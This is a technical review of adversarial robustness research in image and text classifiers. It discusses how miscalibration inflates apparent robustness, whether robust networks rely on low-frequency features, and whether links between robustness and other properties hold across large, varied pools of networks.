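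|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary, made overconfident | 89.0% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| The same, recalibrated | 89.0% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| Adversarially trained (DDi) | 87.9% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| The same, recalibrated | 87.9% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Changing the temperature made the ordinary classifier seem about three times as robust as it was, and recalibration removed almost all of the gain. Making the classifier underconfident had a smaller effect. Its accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 32.2%, but simple recalibration only lowered it to 31.5%. The attacker had to search for the temperature at which attacks worked best to bring accuracy back down to 22.0%.

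The last two rows of the table are more worrying because that classifier's overconfidence was unintentional. Danskin Descent Direction (DDi) is an adversarial training method with promising results on images. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step in its text version that rescales the gradients during training. Adding this step to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, raised apparent accuracy under DeepWordBug to 59.1%, and recalibration lowered it to 21.1%. Without the recalibration test, a researcher could easily have credited DDi with more than tripling robustness, when the real gain was a few points at most.

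Miscalibration of this kind probably doesn't explain the high scores on the RobustBench image leaderboard. The strongest false gains came from overconfidence, and most RobustBench networks are underconfident. AutoAttack also includes a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The risk is greater in papers that use only PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, where a method that raises confidence may be mistaken for a defence.

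A high temperature during training, by contrast, changes what the network learns. Raina and colleagues divided the class scores by 200 throughout training, so the network had to push them much further apart to fit the data. They ran every attack after recalibration to exclude false gains. Compared with the same training at the usual temperature, accuracy rose from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug and from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler. Accuracy on unattacked reviews fell by one percentage point.

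Raina and colleagues suggest that the wider spacing of the scores makes the answer harder to change. That can't be the whole explanation, since multiplying all the scores by a constant also spaces them out but gives no real protection. The training must have changed how the scores respond to changes in the text. Raina and colleagues leave it to future work to find out how.

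## Do robust networks rely more on low-frequency features?

Adversarially trained networks generally depend less on high-frequency detail than ordinary networks do. The evidence is clearest for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, ordinary networks already seem to depend mostly on low and middle frequencies, so adversarial training has less to change. One kind of test suggests that adversarial training makes networks sensitive to a wider range of frequencies.

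### What ordinary networks take from fine detail

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split each CIFAR-10 image into a low-frequency version, which kept patterns with up to r cycles per image, and a high-frequency version, which kept the rest. With r = 12, the low-frequency version looks almost identical to the original, and people can barely see anything in the high-frequency one. Yet for eight test images, a ResNet-18 classified the original and the high-frequency version correctly but misclassified the low-frequency version. Wang and colleagues chose these images as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

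With r = 12, networks trained only on the low-frequency versions of images reached 75.2% accuracy on unaltered images, while those trained only on the high-frequency versions reached 10.0%, no better than guessing. With r = 4, the figures were 61.7% and 20.0%. A network trained on unaltered images scored 85.6%.

High frequencies can carry information about the class even if a network trained on them alone fails on ordinary photographs. Yin and colleagues found that ImageNet networks can exceed 50% accuracy using only high frequencies. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' result, but Yin and colleagues also tested their networks on high-frequency images. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on ordinary photographs, which contain the low frequencies that make up most of an image's contrast and were missing from the training images. The training images had also been stretched to the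 normal brightness range, so fine detail was much fainter in the test images.

As expected, the adversarially trained network hardly responded to frequencies above 12 cycles per image. But it did respond to images containing only frequencies above 4 cycles, while the ordinary network mostly did not. The adversarially trained network was therefore probably using the middle frequencies, between about 4 and 12 cycles.

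The robust network's first-layer filters also looked smoother, with neighbouring weights more alike. Applying a filter to an image multiplies the strength of each frequency by the filter's strength at that frequency. Smooth filters are weak at high frequencies, so they weaken those frequencies in the image. But smooth filters aren't enough to make a network robust. Smoothing an ordinary network's filters by hand raised its accuracy under PGD from 0.3% to only 8.6%, and lowered its clean accuracy by more than 22 points.

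Wang and colleagues argue that using fine detail forces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If removing the fine detail from an image changes a network's answer, and the change to the image is small enough to fall within the attack budget, the network cannot be both right and robust on that image. The logic is sound, but removing fine detail probably changes pixels near sharp edges by far more than the usual budget of 8/255, so the argument may apply to few images at that budget.

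### How adversarial training changes the response to noise and fog

Each point on Yin and colleagues' Fourier heat map gives the error rate on test images altered with one wave pattern:

$$\tilde{x} = x + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

U_{i,j} is a wave pattern with ℓ2 norm 1, whose direction and frequency depend on i and j. The strength v is fixed, and r is randomly +1 or −1. Low frequencies are at the centre of the map and high frequencies are towards the edges, so a network that is insensitive to fine detail has low error rates towards the edges.

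In error maps for three CIFAR-10 networks, the ordinary network made many errors on perturbations at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but increased them at the very lowest. When random noise was confined to the lowest few frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

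This could explain why adversarial training helps with some common corruptions and not others. To measure how much a corruption C affects fine detail, Yin and colleagues applied a high-pass filter H to the change it makes in an image:

$$\text{high-frequency share} = \frac{\|H(C(x)-x)\|^2}{\|C(x)-x\|^2}$$

Much of the change that noise makes to an image is at high frequencies. The same is true of many kinds of blur, which remove fine detail. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change low frequencies. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five levels of severity. The "low-pass" network had a low-pass filter in front of it. AutoAugment trains a network on a varied mixture of image transformations, from which Yin and colleagues removed changes to brightness and contrast.

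| Test images | Ordinary | Adversarial | Gaussian noise | Low-pass | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | 89.8% | 91.6% | 70.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
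| All 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 83.0% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training, Gaussian noise and the low-pass filter all improved accuracy on the high-frequency corruptions shown and reduced it on fog and low contrast. The low-pass network is useful evidence because it had to work without fine detail and had the same strengths and weaknesses as the adversarially trained network.

The adversarially trained network's lower clean accuracy accounts for some of its deficits relative to the ordinary network. Fog lowered its accuracy by 14.6 points from the clean level, compared with 6.3 for the ordinary network, so it was worse at handling fog itself. Reduced contrast lowered its accuracy by 10.3 points, less than the ordinary network's 14.0.

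Frequency does not fully explain robustness, since training on low-frequency noise can make a network worse on fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, but not low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of the image. Fog also differs from random noise in ways that average strength at each frequency does not capture. AutoAugment improved accuracy on both noise and fog, which is another reason for caution about the frequency explanation.

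### A wider band than people use

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian and colleagues added random noise from a band of frequencies one octave wide, rather than one wave pattern at a time. An octave is a doubling of frequency, such as from 28 to 56 cycles per image. They had 14 people and 76 networks sort grey ImageNet pictures, with the contrast reduced to 20%, into 16 broad categories.

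The noise came from one of seven bands, centred at between 1.75 and 112 cycles per image, at one of four strengths. For each band, the researchers found how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. If a little noise is enough, the viewer is sensitive to that band. They then fitted a bell curve to the sensitivities:

$$f(x) = A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here x is the band's position in octaves. The fitted curve, called the viewer's *channel*, has centre μ and height A. Its bandwidth, the width at half height, is 2σ√(ln 4).

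The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, about the same as in earlier experiments with striped patterns and slightly narrower than in those with letters. Most of the networks' channels were two to four times as wide. A vision transformer had the narrowest, at 2.30 octaves, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had the widest, at 5.98. The ResNet-50's channel covers nearly the full range tested, so its exact width depends heavily on the fitted curve.

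Networks with narrower channels had a stronger shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias, and bandwidth, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 51%. Across all 76 networks, only peak sensitivity was significantly related to adversarial robustness. Among the adversarially trained ResNet-50s, however, the three properties together explained 66% of the variance in accuracy under PGD attack.

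The 66% is weaker evidence than the 51%. The ResNet-50s differed only in their training budget, and the paper lists ten budgets. With ten networks, three properties unrelated to robustness would explain a third of the variance on average, compared with 4% for 76 networks. Bandwidth and peak sensitivity were each significantly related to robustness on their own, but any property that changes steadily with the training budget would be too. Researchers have since repeated the measurement on 48 ResNet-50s trained in many different ways.

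Surprisingly, adversarial training widened the channel, so the more robust of these networks were less like people. Subramanian and colleagues still suggest that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust, since people have narrow channels and resist these attacks, but nothing in their data on adversarially trained networks supports this. The channel also didn't widen steadily as the budget increased. It was widest in the network with a budget of 1, although others had budgets of 3 and 5.

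### Where attacks put their changes

Adversarial perturbations often look like fine grain, and early defences tried to remove them by blurring images or compressing them as JPEGs. These defences failed against attackers who took them into account. In Yin and colleagues' heat map, an ordinary network is fragile at nearly all frequencies, which suggests that the defences failed because attackers who could not use high frequencies could use lower ones instead.

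On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues found that PGD attacks on an ordinary network spread their changes about evenly over all frequencies. Low frequencies dominate in photographs, so these changes contained relatively more fine detail than a photograph does. Attacks on an adversarially trained network had a spectrum much closer to that of a photograph.

The pattern is different for larger and more varied images. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which frequencies in a PGD perturbation most affected a network's output. They divided the perturbation into 64 frequencies using the discrete cosine transform, which is similar to the Fourier transform. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, high frequencies had the most effect, and adversarial training shifted the effect towards lower ones. For TinyImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet)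 and ImageNet, low and middle frequencies already had the most effect, and adversarial training only concentrated the effect there further.

Attacks confined to a single frequency gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the ordinary network and low-frequency attacks against the adversarially trained one. On the other two datasets, adversarial training improved resistance at all frequencies but didn't change which were the most vulnerable. A little of each attack spread into other frequencies, because an ℓ∞ attack keeps only the sign of each pixel's change.

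Maiya and colleagues also removed frequencies during training and tested the networks on complete images. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest quarter hardly affected accuracy on TinyImageNet or ImageNet. The difference between datasets remained when they shrank the larger images, so image size alone doesn't seem to explain it.

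Some researchers conclude that the frequencies in an attack depend on the dataset, but they also depend on the network. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that attacks on a network that relies more on low frequencies had more of their changes at those frequencies than attacks on an ordinary network. Adversarial training can change which frequencies a network relies on, so the same dataset can produce different attack spectra.

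Not all studies find a shift to low frequencies. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* reports that attacked and clean images differ mainly in the middle and high frequencies, for adversarially trained networks as well as ordinary ones. The method of comparison may explain this result, because photographs contain so little high-frequency detail that a small addition looks large relative to what was already there, even if most of the perturbation is at low frequencies.

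### Does the training data set the preference?

Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, give a mathematical reason why networks would be most sensitive to the frequencies that are strongest in their training images. In photographs, low frequencies are the strongest because power falls roughly as 1/f, where f is the frequency.

They begin with a linear network that multiplies the amount of each frequency k in an image by a weight v_k and adds the results. Training usually includes *weight decay*, a penalty of strength λ on the sum of the squared weights. If the amounts of different frequencies are uncorrelated and the network has one layer, the best weights under squared error are

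$$v_k \approx \frac{\tau_k}{\tau_k + \lambda}\; v_k^{\text{LS}}$$

Here τ_k is how much frequency k varies between training images, and v_k^LS is the best weight without the penalty. If λ = 1, a strong frequency with τ = 9 keeps 90% of its weight, and a weak one with τ = 0.1 keeps only 9%. A weak frequency needs a large weight to have much influence, and weight decay penalises large weights.

In a deeper network, v_k is a product of L weights, one from each layer. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal in size, which gives a penalty of L|v_k|^{2/L}. With many layers, this penalty is nearly the same for any nonzero v_k, however small, so it favours dropping weak frequencies even more strongly.

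The same calculation suggests why adversarial training might favour low frequencies, although Godfrey and colleagues do not make this argument. Moayeri and colleagues showed that an ℓ2 attack on a linear model does damage in proportion to the size of the model's weights. Training against the attack therefore shrinks the weights, much as weight decay does, and shrinks those on the weak, high frequencies most.

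Godfrey and colleagues tested their predictions on CIFAR-10 and on ten easy ImageNet classes by measuring how steeply a network's output changes as a small amount of each frequency is added. In simple convolutional networks, sensitivity to each frequency followed that frequency's strength in the training images, and stronger weight decay made the match closer. Greater depth also made it closer in one family of networks, but the evidence was less clear in another. Networks trained on images without low frequencies became relatively more sensitive to middle frequencies, though some sensitivity to low frequencies remained unexplained.

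The predictions could fail for networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers. This is a serious limitation because much of the evidence on robustness comes from ResNets, which have these connections. Another problem is that the theory predicts a low-frequency preference for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because low frequencies dominate the images in both, but Maiya and colleagues found that the datasets differed, with a high-frequency preference on CIFAR-10. Residual connections in their ResNet-18 might partly explain this, but the team saw the same pattern in VGG-16, which has none.

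### Do middle frequencies help with fog?

If adversarially trained networks struggle with fog because they rely too much on low frequencies, a network that also uses middle frequencies might do better. *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (Machiraju, Choung and colleagues, 2022) tested four networks inspired by animal vision. Retina samples an image more finely at its point of focus than at the edges. CNNF has feedback connections that let later layers correct earlier ones. MiceV1 learned to imitate activity in the visual cortex of mice, and VOneNet begins with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex.

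Each bio-inspired network was compared with an ordinary and an adversarially trained network of the same architecture on low-pass filtered images. When only the lowest frequencies remained, the adversarially trained networks did best, which is direct evidence that they use coarse information well. The bio-inspired networks gained most when the middle frequencies were restored, and the ordinary networks gained more than the others from the highest frequencies.

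The table gives accuracy on fog and reduced contrast. VOneNet's results are for ImageNet-C and the others are for CIFAR-10-C.

| Design | Ordinary: fog / contrast | Adversarial, 4/255: fog / contrast | Bio-inspired: fog / contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 81.4% / 66.5% | 60.0% / 44.5% | 80.6% / 68.1% |
| CNNF | 80.1% / 59.9% | 62.3% / 47.4% | 89.5% / 90.1% |
| MiceV1 | 88.3% / 75.2% | 64.9% / 49.6% | 71.6% / 62.1% |
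| VOneNet | 43.4% / 36.0% | 7.0% / 8.4% | 30.4% / 27.5% |

All four bio-inspired networks beat their adversarially trained counterparts on both corruptions. Machiraju and colleagues credit the networks' mixture of low and middle frequencies, but only CNNF did better on fog than its ordinary counterpart. If middle frequencies were enough to handle fog, the other three should have done better too. CNNF's feedback, which Machiraju and colleagues also think matters, is a more likely reason for its success. The bio-inspired networks resisted only very small attacks, and adversarially trained networks did much better at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255.

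### Why the measures disagree

Filtering an image, adding noise to it and attacking it can lead to different conclusions about which frequencies a network relies on. Suppose a network's score is a + 2b, where a is the amount of a low-frequency pattern and b the amount of a high-frequency one, and that in typical photographs a is about 10 and b about 1. Filtering out the low frequency changes the score by 10, while filtering out the high frequency changes it by only 2, so the network seems to depend mainly on low frequencies. But adding one unit of noise to a changes the score by 1, while adding it to b changes the score by 2, which suggests that the network depends more on high frequencies. An ℓ2 attack suggests the same, because it changes b twice as much as a.

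If adversarial training reduces the weight on b from 2 to 0.5, the noise test and the attack both indicate reliance on low frequencies, as the filtering test already did before the change. Adversarial training can therefore shift a network to low frequencies by one measure and barely shift it by another. Results from human observers also depend on the method, as Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge, since filtering letters gives different results from adding noise to them.

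Noise and attacks give the same result in this example because the score is a simple sum. In a deep network, a large random disturbance can have quite different effects from a small, carefully chosen one. Yin and colleagues used waves much larger than adversarial perturbations, whereas Godfrey and colleagues measured the response to extremely small changes. This may be partly why an ordinary network looked most fragile at high frequencies in the first experiment and most sensitive to low frequencies in the second.

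The wide channels of adversarially trained networks may simply be a result of testing at low contrast. Subramanian and colleagues reduced the contrast of every picture to 20% before adding noise. Machiraju and colleagues found that reducing contrast lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks far more than that of ordinary networks. If low contrast had already brought a network's accuracy close to the 50% threshold, a little noise in almost any band would push it below. The network would then seem sensitive to a wide range of frequencies even if it relied on only a few. Repeating the test at full contrast, with weaker noise, would show how much of the widening remains.

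## Do the links hold when many different kinds of network are compared?

Two properties can rise together across a mixed collection of networks even if they move in opposite directions within every group in it. Suppose six networks each have a rank for robustness and a rank for some other property, with 1 the lowest. Family A has the rank pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1), and family B has (4, 5), (5, 6) and (6, 4). Over all six networks the squared rank differences sum to 12, so Spearman's coefficient is

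$$1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.66$$

Within each family, the squared rank differences sum to 6, so the coefficient for its three networks is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Every network in family B ranks above every network in family A on both properties, perhaps because family B is newer. This gap between the families produces all of the positive correlation of 0.66, so someone trying to improve a network in family A would be wrong to rely on that figure.

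Three large studies have looked for the links between robustness and other properties in more varied sets of networks. Most of the links weaken or disappear in these sets, though in some cases the measurements explain this better than the networks do.

### A pool of 326 networks

Hesse and colleagues measured nine properties of 326 public ImageNet networks and correlated every pair of properties. Their robustness score uses two attacks, single-step FGSM and ten-step PGD, with a budget of 8/255, twice the usual one for ImageNet. They divide the accuracy under each attack by the clean accuracy, and take the square root of the product:

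$$\text{robustness score} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{FGSM}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}} \times \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{PGD}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}}}$$

A network that keeps half its accuracy under FGSM but only 3% of it under PGD still scores 0.12 for adversarial robustness. The corruption score is accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by clean accuracy. The out-of-distribution (OOD) score combines five such ratios, one each for artistic renditions, sketches, restyled photographs, edge drawings and silhouettes.

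Liu and colleagues had found that more robust networks also cope better with corruptions and OOD images. Hesse and colleagues got the same result from a similar pool of networks, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.69. But over all 326 networks, the correlations were 0.01 and −0.08, neither significantly different from zero (p = 0.84 and 0.15). Robustness was not significantly related to calibration error either (0.07, p = 0.23), although Grabinski and colleagues had linked adversarial training to better calibration.

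The individual networks in this table show how the larger pool could erase the correlation. The first four are ordinary networks of kinds included in the smaller pool.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robustness score | Corruption score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| XCiT-M | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
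| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-50, A1 training recipe | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are several years older than ConvNeXt-B and XCiT-M, and the newer networks do better on everything. Much of the 0.65 may therefore come from progress between generations, like the gap between families A and B. Adversarial training greatly raised the ResNet-50's robustness score, but it didn't improve the corruption score and it lowered the OOD score. The network trained with the A1 recipe has the highest robustness score in the table and a corruption score close to zero.

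Dividing by clean accuracy does not remove its influence, because the robustness score still has a correlation of 0.44 with clean accuracy. A partial correlation estimates how two properties, a and b, go together among networks with equal values of a third, c:

$$r_{ab \cdot c} = \frac{r_{ab} - r_{ac}\,r_{bc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ac}^2)(1-r_{bc}^2)}}$$

The table applies the formula to the published coefficients. For example, shape bias has a correlation of 0.17 with robustness and 0.26 with clean accuracy, and robustness and clean accuracy have a correlation of 0.44. The numerator is therefore 0.17 − 0.44 × 0.26 = 0.06, and the denominator is 0.87, so the partial correlation between shape bias and robustness is only 0.06. Object focus is one minus the drop in accuracy on the ImageNet-9 background test.

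| Property | Correlation with robustness score | After allowing for clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption score | 0.01 | −0.37 |
| OOD score | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| Calibration error | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Shape bias | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Object focus | 0.45 | 0.21 |

The link with shape bias almost disappears, and about half of the link with object focus remains. The negative values for the corruption and OOD scores are more surprising. They suggest that, among equally accurate networks, those more robust to attacks are less robust to corruptions. The A1 recipe and related recipes probably account for much of this.

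### Fifty-seven networks that only look robust

Wightman and colleagues designed the training recipes A1, A2 and A3, which combine altered training images, modern optimisers and a loss that lets an image have several correct labels. The recipes differ mainly in length, with 600, 300 and 100 passes through the training data respectively. None of them uses adversarial examples. The pool includes 57 networks trained with these recipes, covering 19 architectures for each recipe.

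The table compares their average robustness scores with those of the same architectures after ordinary training and those of 11 adversarially trained networks. In an appendix, Hesse and colleagues repeated the measurement with AutoAttack.

| Training | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| A1 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial | 0.52 | 0.68 |

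By the main measure, A1 training makes a network almost as robust as adversarial training does, but AutoAttack shows that nearly all of this robustness is false. AutoAttack was probably run with a smaller perturbation budget than the weaker attacks, such as the usual 4/255, because the adversarially trained networks score higher under it, which is almost impossible with equal budgets. If so, the A1 networks failed even though the attack could change the images less.

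Hesse and colleagues suggest that the A1 to A3 recipes move the decision boundary away from the training images, which makes attacks harder, but also encourage a kind of overfitting, which hurts performance on corrupted images. The AutoAttack result is strong evidence against the first half of this explanation. The second half is also questionable, because longer training should cause more overfitting, yet A3, the shortest recipe, has the lowest average corruption score (0.04, against 0.06 for A1 and A2).

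These corruption scores are suspiciously low. ImageNet-C includes mild corruptions that barely affect most networks, and AlexNet, which is far less accurate on clean images, scores 0.34. Some networks with ordinary training show the same pattern. RegNet is a family of convolutional networks in several sizes, and three neighbouring sizes with ordinary training have almost the same clean accuracy:

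| RegNet size | Clean accuracy | Robustness score | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 GF | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| 4 GF | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 8 GF | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.57 |

The middle size probably stands out because the tests prepared images differently for certain networks, for example by scaling the pixel values differently, rather than because of the size itself. Nothing in the paper confirms this, but whatever the cause, it seems to both raise the robustness score and lower the corruption score.

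A group like this can hide a strong correlation in the rest of the pool. Suppose eight of ten networks have robustness ranks 1 to 8 and corruption ranks 3 to 10, in exactly the same order. The other two have robustness ranks 9 and 10 but corruption ranks 1 and 2. The squared rank differences sum to 8 × 4 + 2 × 64 = 160, so the rank correlation for all ten is 1 − 960/990, or 0.03. The 57 networks make up about a sixth of the real pool, and not all of them are at the top for robustness, so their effect is smaller than in this example, but it could still be large.

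Results for subgroups fit this explanation. Robustness is negatively correlated with the corruption and OOD scores among convolutional networks but positively correlated with them among transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The negative correlations appear only in convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet data, not in those trained on a larger version with about 21,000 classes. All 57 A1 to A3 networks are convolutional and were trained on the standard data.

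Vision-language networks, which learn from captioned images and classify a picture by finding the class name that fits it best, are another unusual group. Hesse and colleagues compared 24 of them with ordinary networks. The vision-language networks had a higher average OOD score (1.00 against 0.56) but a lower robustness score (0.10 against 0.18). Their training data probably included many drawings and paintings, so they weaken the correlation between robustness and OOD accuracy for a reason unrelated to adversarial training.

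### Why AutoAttack doesn't settle the question

Hesse and colleagues report that all their statistically significant correlations led to the same conclusions under AutoAttack. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because Spearman's coefficient depends only on rank order. The A1 to A3 networks score 0.05 under AutoAttack and their ordinary counterparts score 0.03, so the A1 to A3 networks still tend to rank higher even though both groups have almost no robustness.

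The whole pool has the same problem. Only about a dozen of the 326 networks were adversarially trained. With AutoAttack, the pool's average score, excluding the most extreme networks, fell from about 0.2 to 0.04. Most of the ranking therefore depends on tiny differences between networks that nearly always fail. A correlation near zero in this pool is weak evidence about what happens when robustness rises from 5% to 60%.

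Hesse and colleagues kept FGSM and PGD as their main attacks partly because AutoAttack breaks nearly every ordinary network. They also cite criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image size. Networks are hard to rank when most of them get almost the same score. But if most of them aren't robust, the low scores are correct, and the differences in score under a weaker attack partly reflect how well the networks withstand a poor attack.

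### Eleven networks with and without adversarial training

This study's more useful evidence comes from a much smaller comparison, in which Hesse and colleagues paired 11 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same or nearly the same architecture. Six of the pairs are ConvNeXts, three are transformers and two are ResNets.

| Average | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Significance |
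|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 | p < 0.05 |
| Robustness score | 0.12 | 0.52 | p < 0.05 |
| Shape bias | 0.29 | 0.72 | p < 0.05 |
| Corruption score | 0.66 | 0.62 | p ≥ 0.2 |
| OOD score | 0.60 | 0.63 | p ≥ 0.2 |
| Calibration error | 0.0056 | 0.0068 | p < 0.2 |
| Object focus | 0.94 | 0.93 | p ≥ 0.2 |

The increase in shape bias is by far the clearest change apart from robustness itself. Across the whole pool, the correlation between shape bias and robustness was only 0.17, because most of the variation in robustness scores has nothing to do with adversarial training. Shape bias is therefore linked much more clearly to adversarial training than to whatever makes one ordinary network score slightly higher on robustness than another.

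Hesse and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves OOD robustness, but the increase from 0.60 to 0.63 is not statistically significant. It also comes from measuring robustness as OOD accuracy divided by clean accuracy. Multiplying the average ratios by the average clean accuracies gives roughly 49% accuracy on OOD images for the ordinary networks and 47% for the adversarially trained ones. For corrupted images, the same calculation gives about 54% and 46%.

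Individual networks vary widely around the average. An ordinary ConvNeXt-L has an OOD score of 0.67. One team's adversarially trained version scores 0.86 and another's scores 0.49, although the two versions have the same robustness score (0.59) and nearly the same clean accuracy, corruption score and shape bias. The OOD score may exaggerate the difference. It is the geometric mean of the results on five test sets (the fifth root of their product), so one bad result lowers it sharply. A network with 0.86 on four sets and 0.05 on the fifth would score 0.49. Even so, robustness alone evidently doesn't determine the OOD score.

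### Which networks become worse calibrated?

The calibration errors in this comparison are much smaller than the usual ECE because they combine ECE with a second measure, the adaptive calibration error. This measure looks at the probability that the network gives to each of the 1,000 classes, not just the one it picks. It sorts these probabilities into ranges that adapt to the data and averages the gaps between probability and accuracy:

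$$\mathrm{ACE} = \frac{1}{CR}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left|\mathrm{acc}(r,c) - \mathrm{conf}(r,c)\right|$$

C is the number of classes and R is the number of ranges. For any one image, a network gives almost all the classes a probability near zero, so most of the gaps are tiny. The reported calibration error is the geometric mean of ECE and this average.

Averaging the published scores by type of architecture shows where the increase comes from.

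| Architecture | Pairs | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 0.0078 | 0.0074 |
| Transformer | 3 | 0.0036 | 0.0079 |
| ResNet | 2 | 0.0022 | 0.0032 |

Adversarial training more than doubled calibration error in the transformers but hardly changed it in the ConvNeXts. The ConvNeXts trained without it were already poorly calibrated, so there was less room for calibration to get worse. The comparison included only three transformers, so this may not be a general difference between the architectures, but the average effect does depend on which architectures are compared.

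The choice of ordinary networks matters just as much. Hesse and colleagues also tried to reproduce Grabinski and colleagues' finding with three ResNets, and found a mean ECE of 0.27 for the ordinary versions and 0.09 for the robust ones. They take this to suggest that the earlier finding holds for ResNets but disappears in a more varied pool. However, two of those three architectures, ResNet-50 and a wider version of it, are also in the table above, where the ordinary networks are better calibrated.

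The two measures of calibration probably can't explain this contradiction. The ordinary ResNet-50 has a combined error of 0.0021, so an ECE of 0.27 would require an adaptive error of about 0.000016, which is implausibly low. An ordinary ResNet-152 in another of the paper's checks has an ECE of only 0.05. The reproduction may therefore have used different weights for the ordinary ResNets, since public libraries offer several sets for the same architecture. If so, the apparent effect of adversarial training on calibration reversed when the baseline changed, even without adding any new architectures.

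### One architecture trained in 48 ways

Using a single architecture removes many of these difficulties. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet without outside data. The training methods included the original one, training on altered images, training on images restyled so that texture doesn't help identify the object, adversarial training with several ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, and the A1 to A3 recipes. Some networks first learned without labels, by matching altered views of the same image, and one had random convolutional filters.

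Gavrikov and Keuper ran all the tests on one system with the same image preparation because they had found that some authors prepared test images inconsistently, which made published scores impossible to compare. Even small differences in how software decodes a JPEG can affect accuracy. Inconsistent preparation is also a plausible cause of the odd corruption scores in the larger pool.

They measured each network's shape bias, its reliance on low frequencies and its reliance on high frequencies. For shape bias, they used the usual images with conflicting shape and texture. For low-frequency reliance, they filtered the test images to keep only the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the spectrum, divided accuracy on the filtered images by clean accuracy, and averaged the four results. They measured high-frequency reliance the same way, but kept the highest frequencies.

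The third measure was Subramanian and colleagues' channel, the range of frequencies in which noise disrupts recognition. Adversarially trained networks have poor accuracy on the low-contrast images in that test, so Gavrikov and Keuper divided each network's accuracy on the noisy images by its accuracy on the same images without noise. For a network that gets 56% of the low-contrast images right, the threshold is now 28% accuracy instead of 50%. They also tested all 1,000 classes instead of 16 broad ones, and used the whole validation set.

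They then compared these measures with performance on four groups of tests:

| Group | Tests |
|---|---|
| Familiar images | ImageNet, ImageNet with corrected labels, ImageNetV2 |
| Robustness | ImageNet-C, ten further corruptions, ImageNet-A |
| Changed concepts | Renditions, sketches, restyled photographs |
| Attacks | PGD |

None of the feature measures predicted performance in all four groups. Many correlations from earlier studies disappeared once the architecture was fixed, and some measures showed no correlation. On familiar images, stronger shape bias was strongly and consistently correlated with lower accuracy, with no notable outliers. Surprisingly, networks that preferred high frequencies tended to generalise better. Both results count against the idea that networks generalise better when they use the same features as people.

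Accuracy under PGD was not correlated with results on most of the other tests. This supports the finding of weak correlations in the pool of 326 networks, and here differences in architecture and inconsistent image preparation cannot explain the result. The scores of the A1 to A3 networks may still be inflated, since PGD is one of the two attacks that inflated them before.

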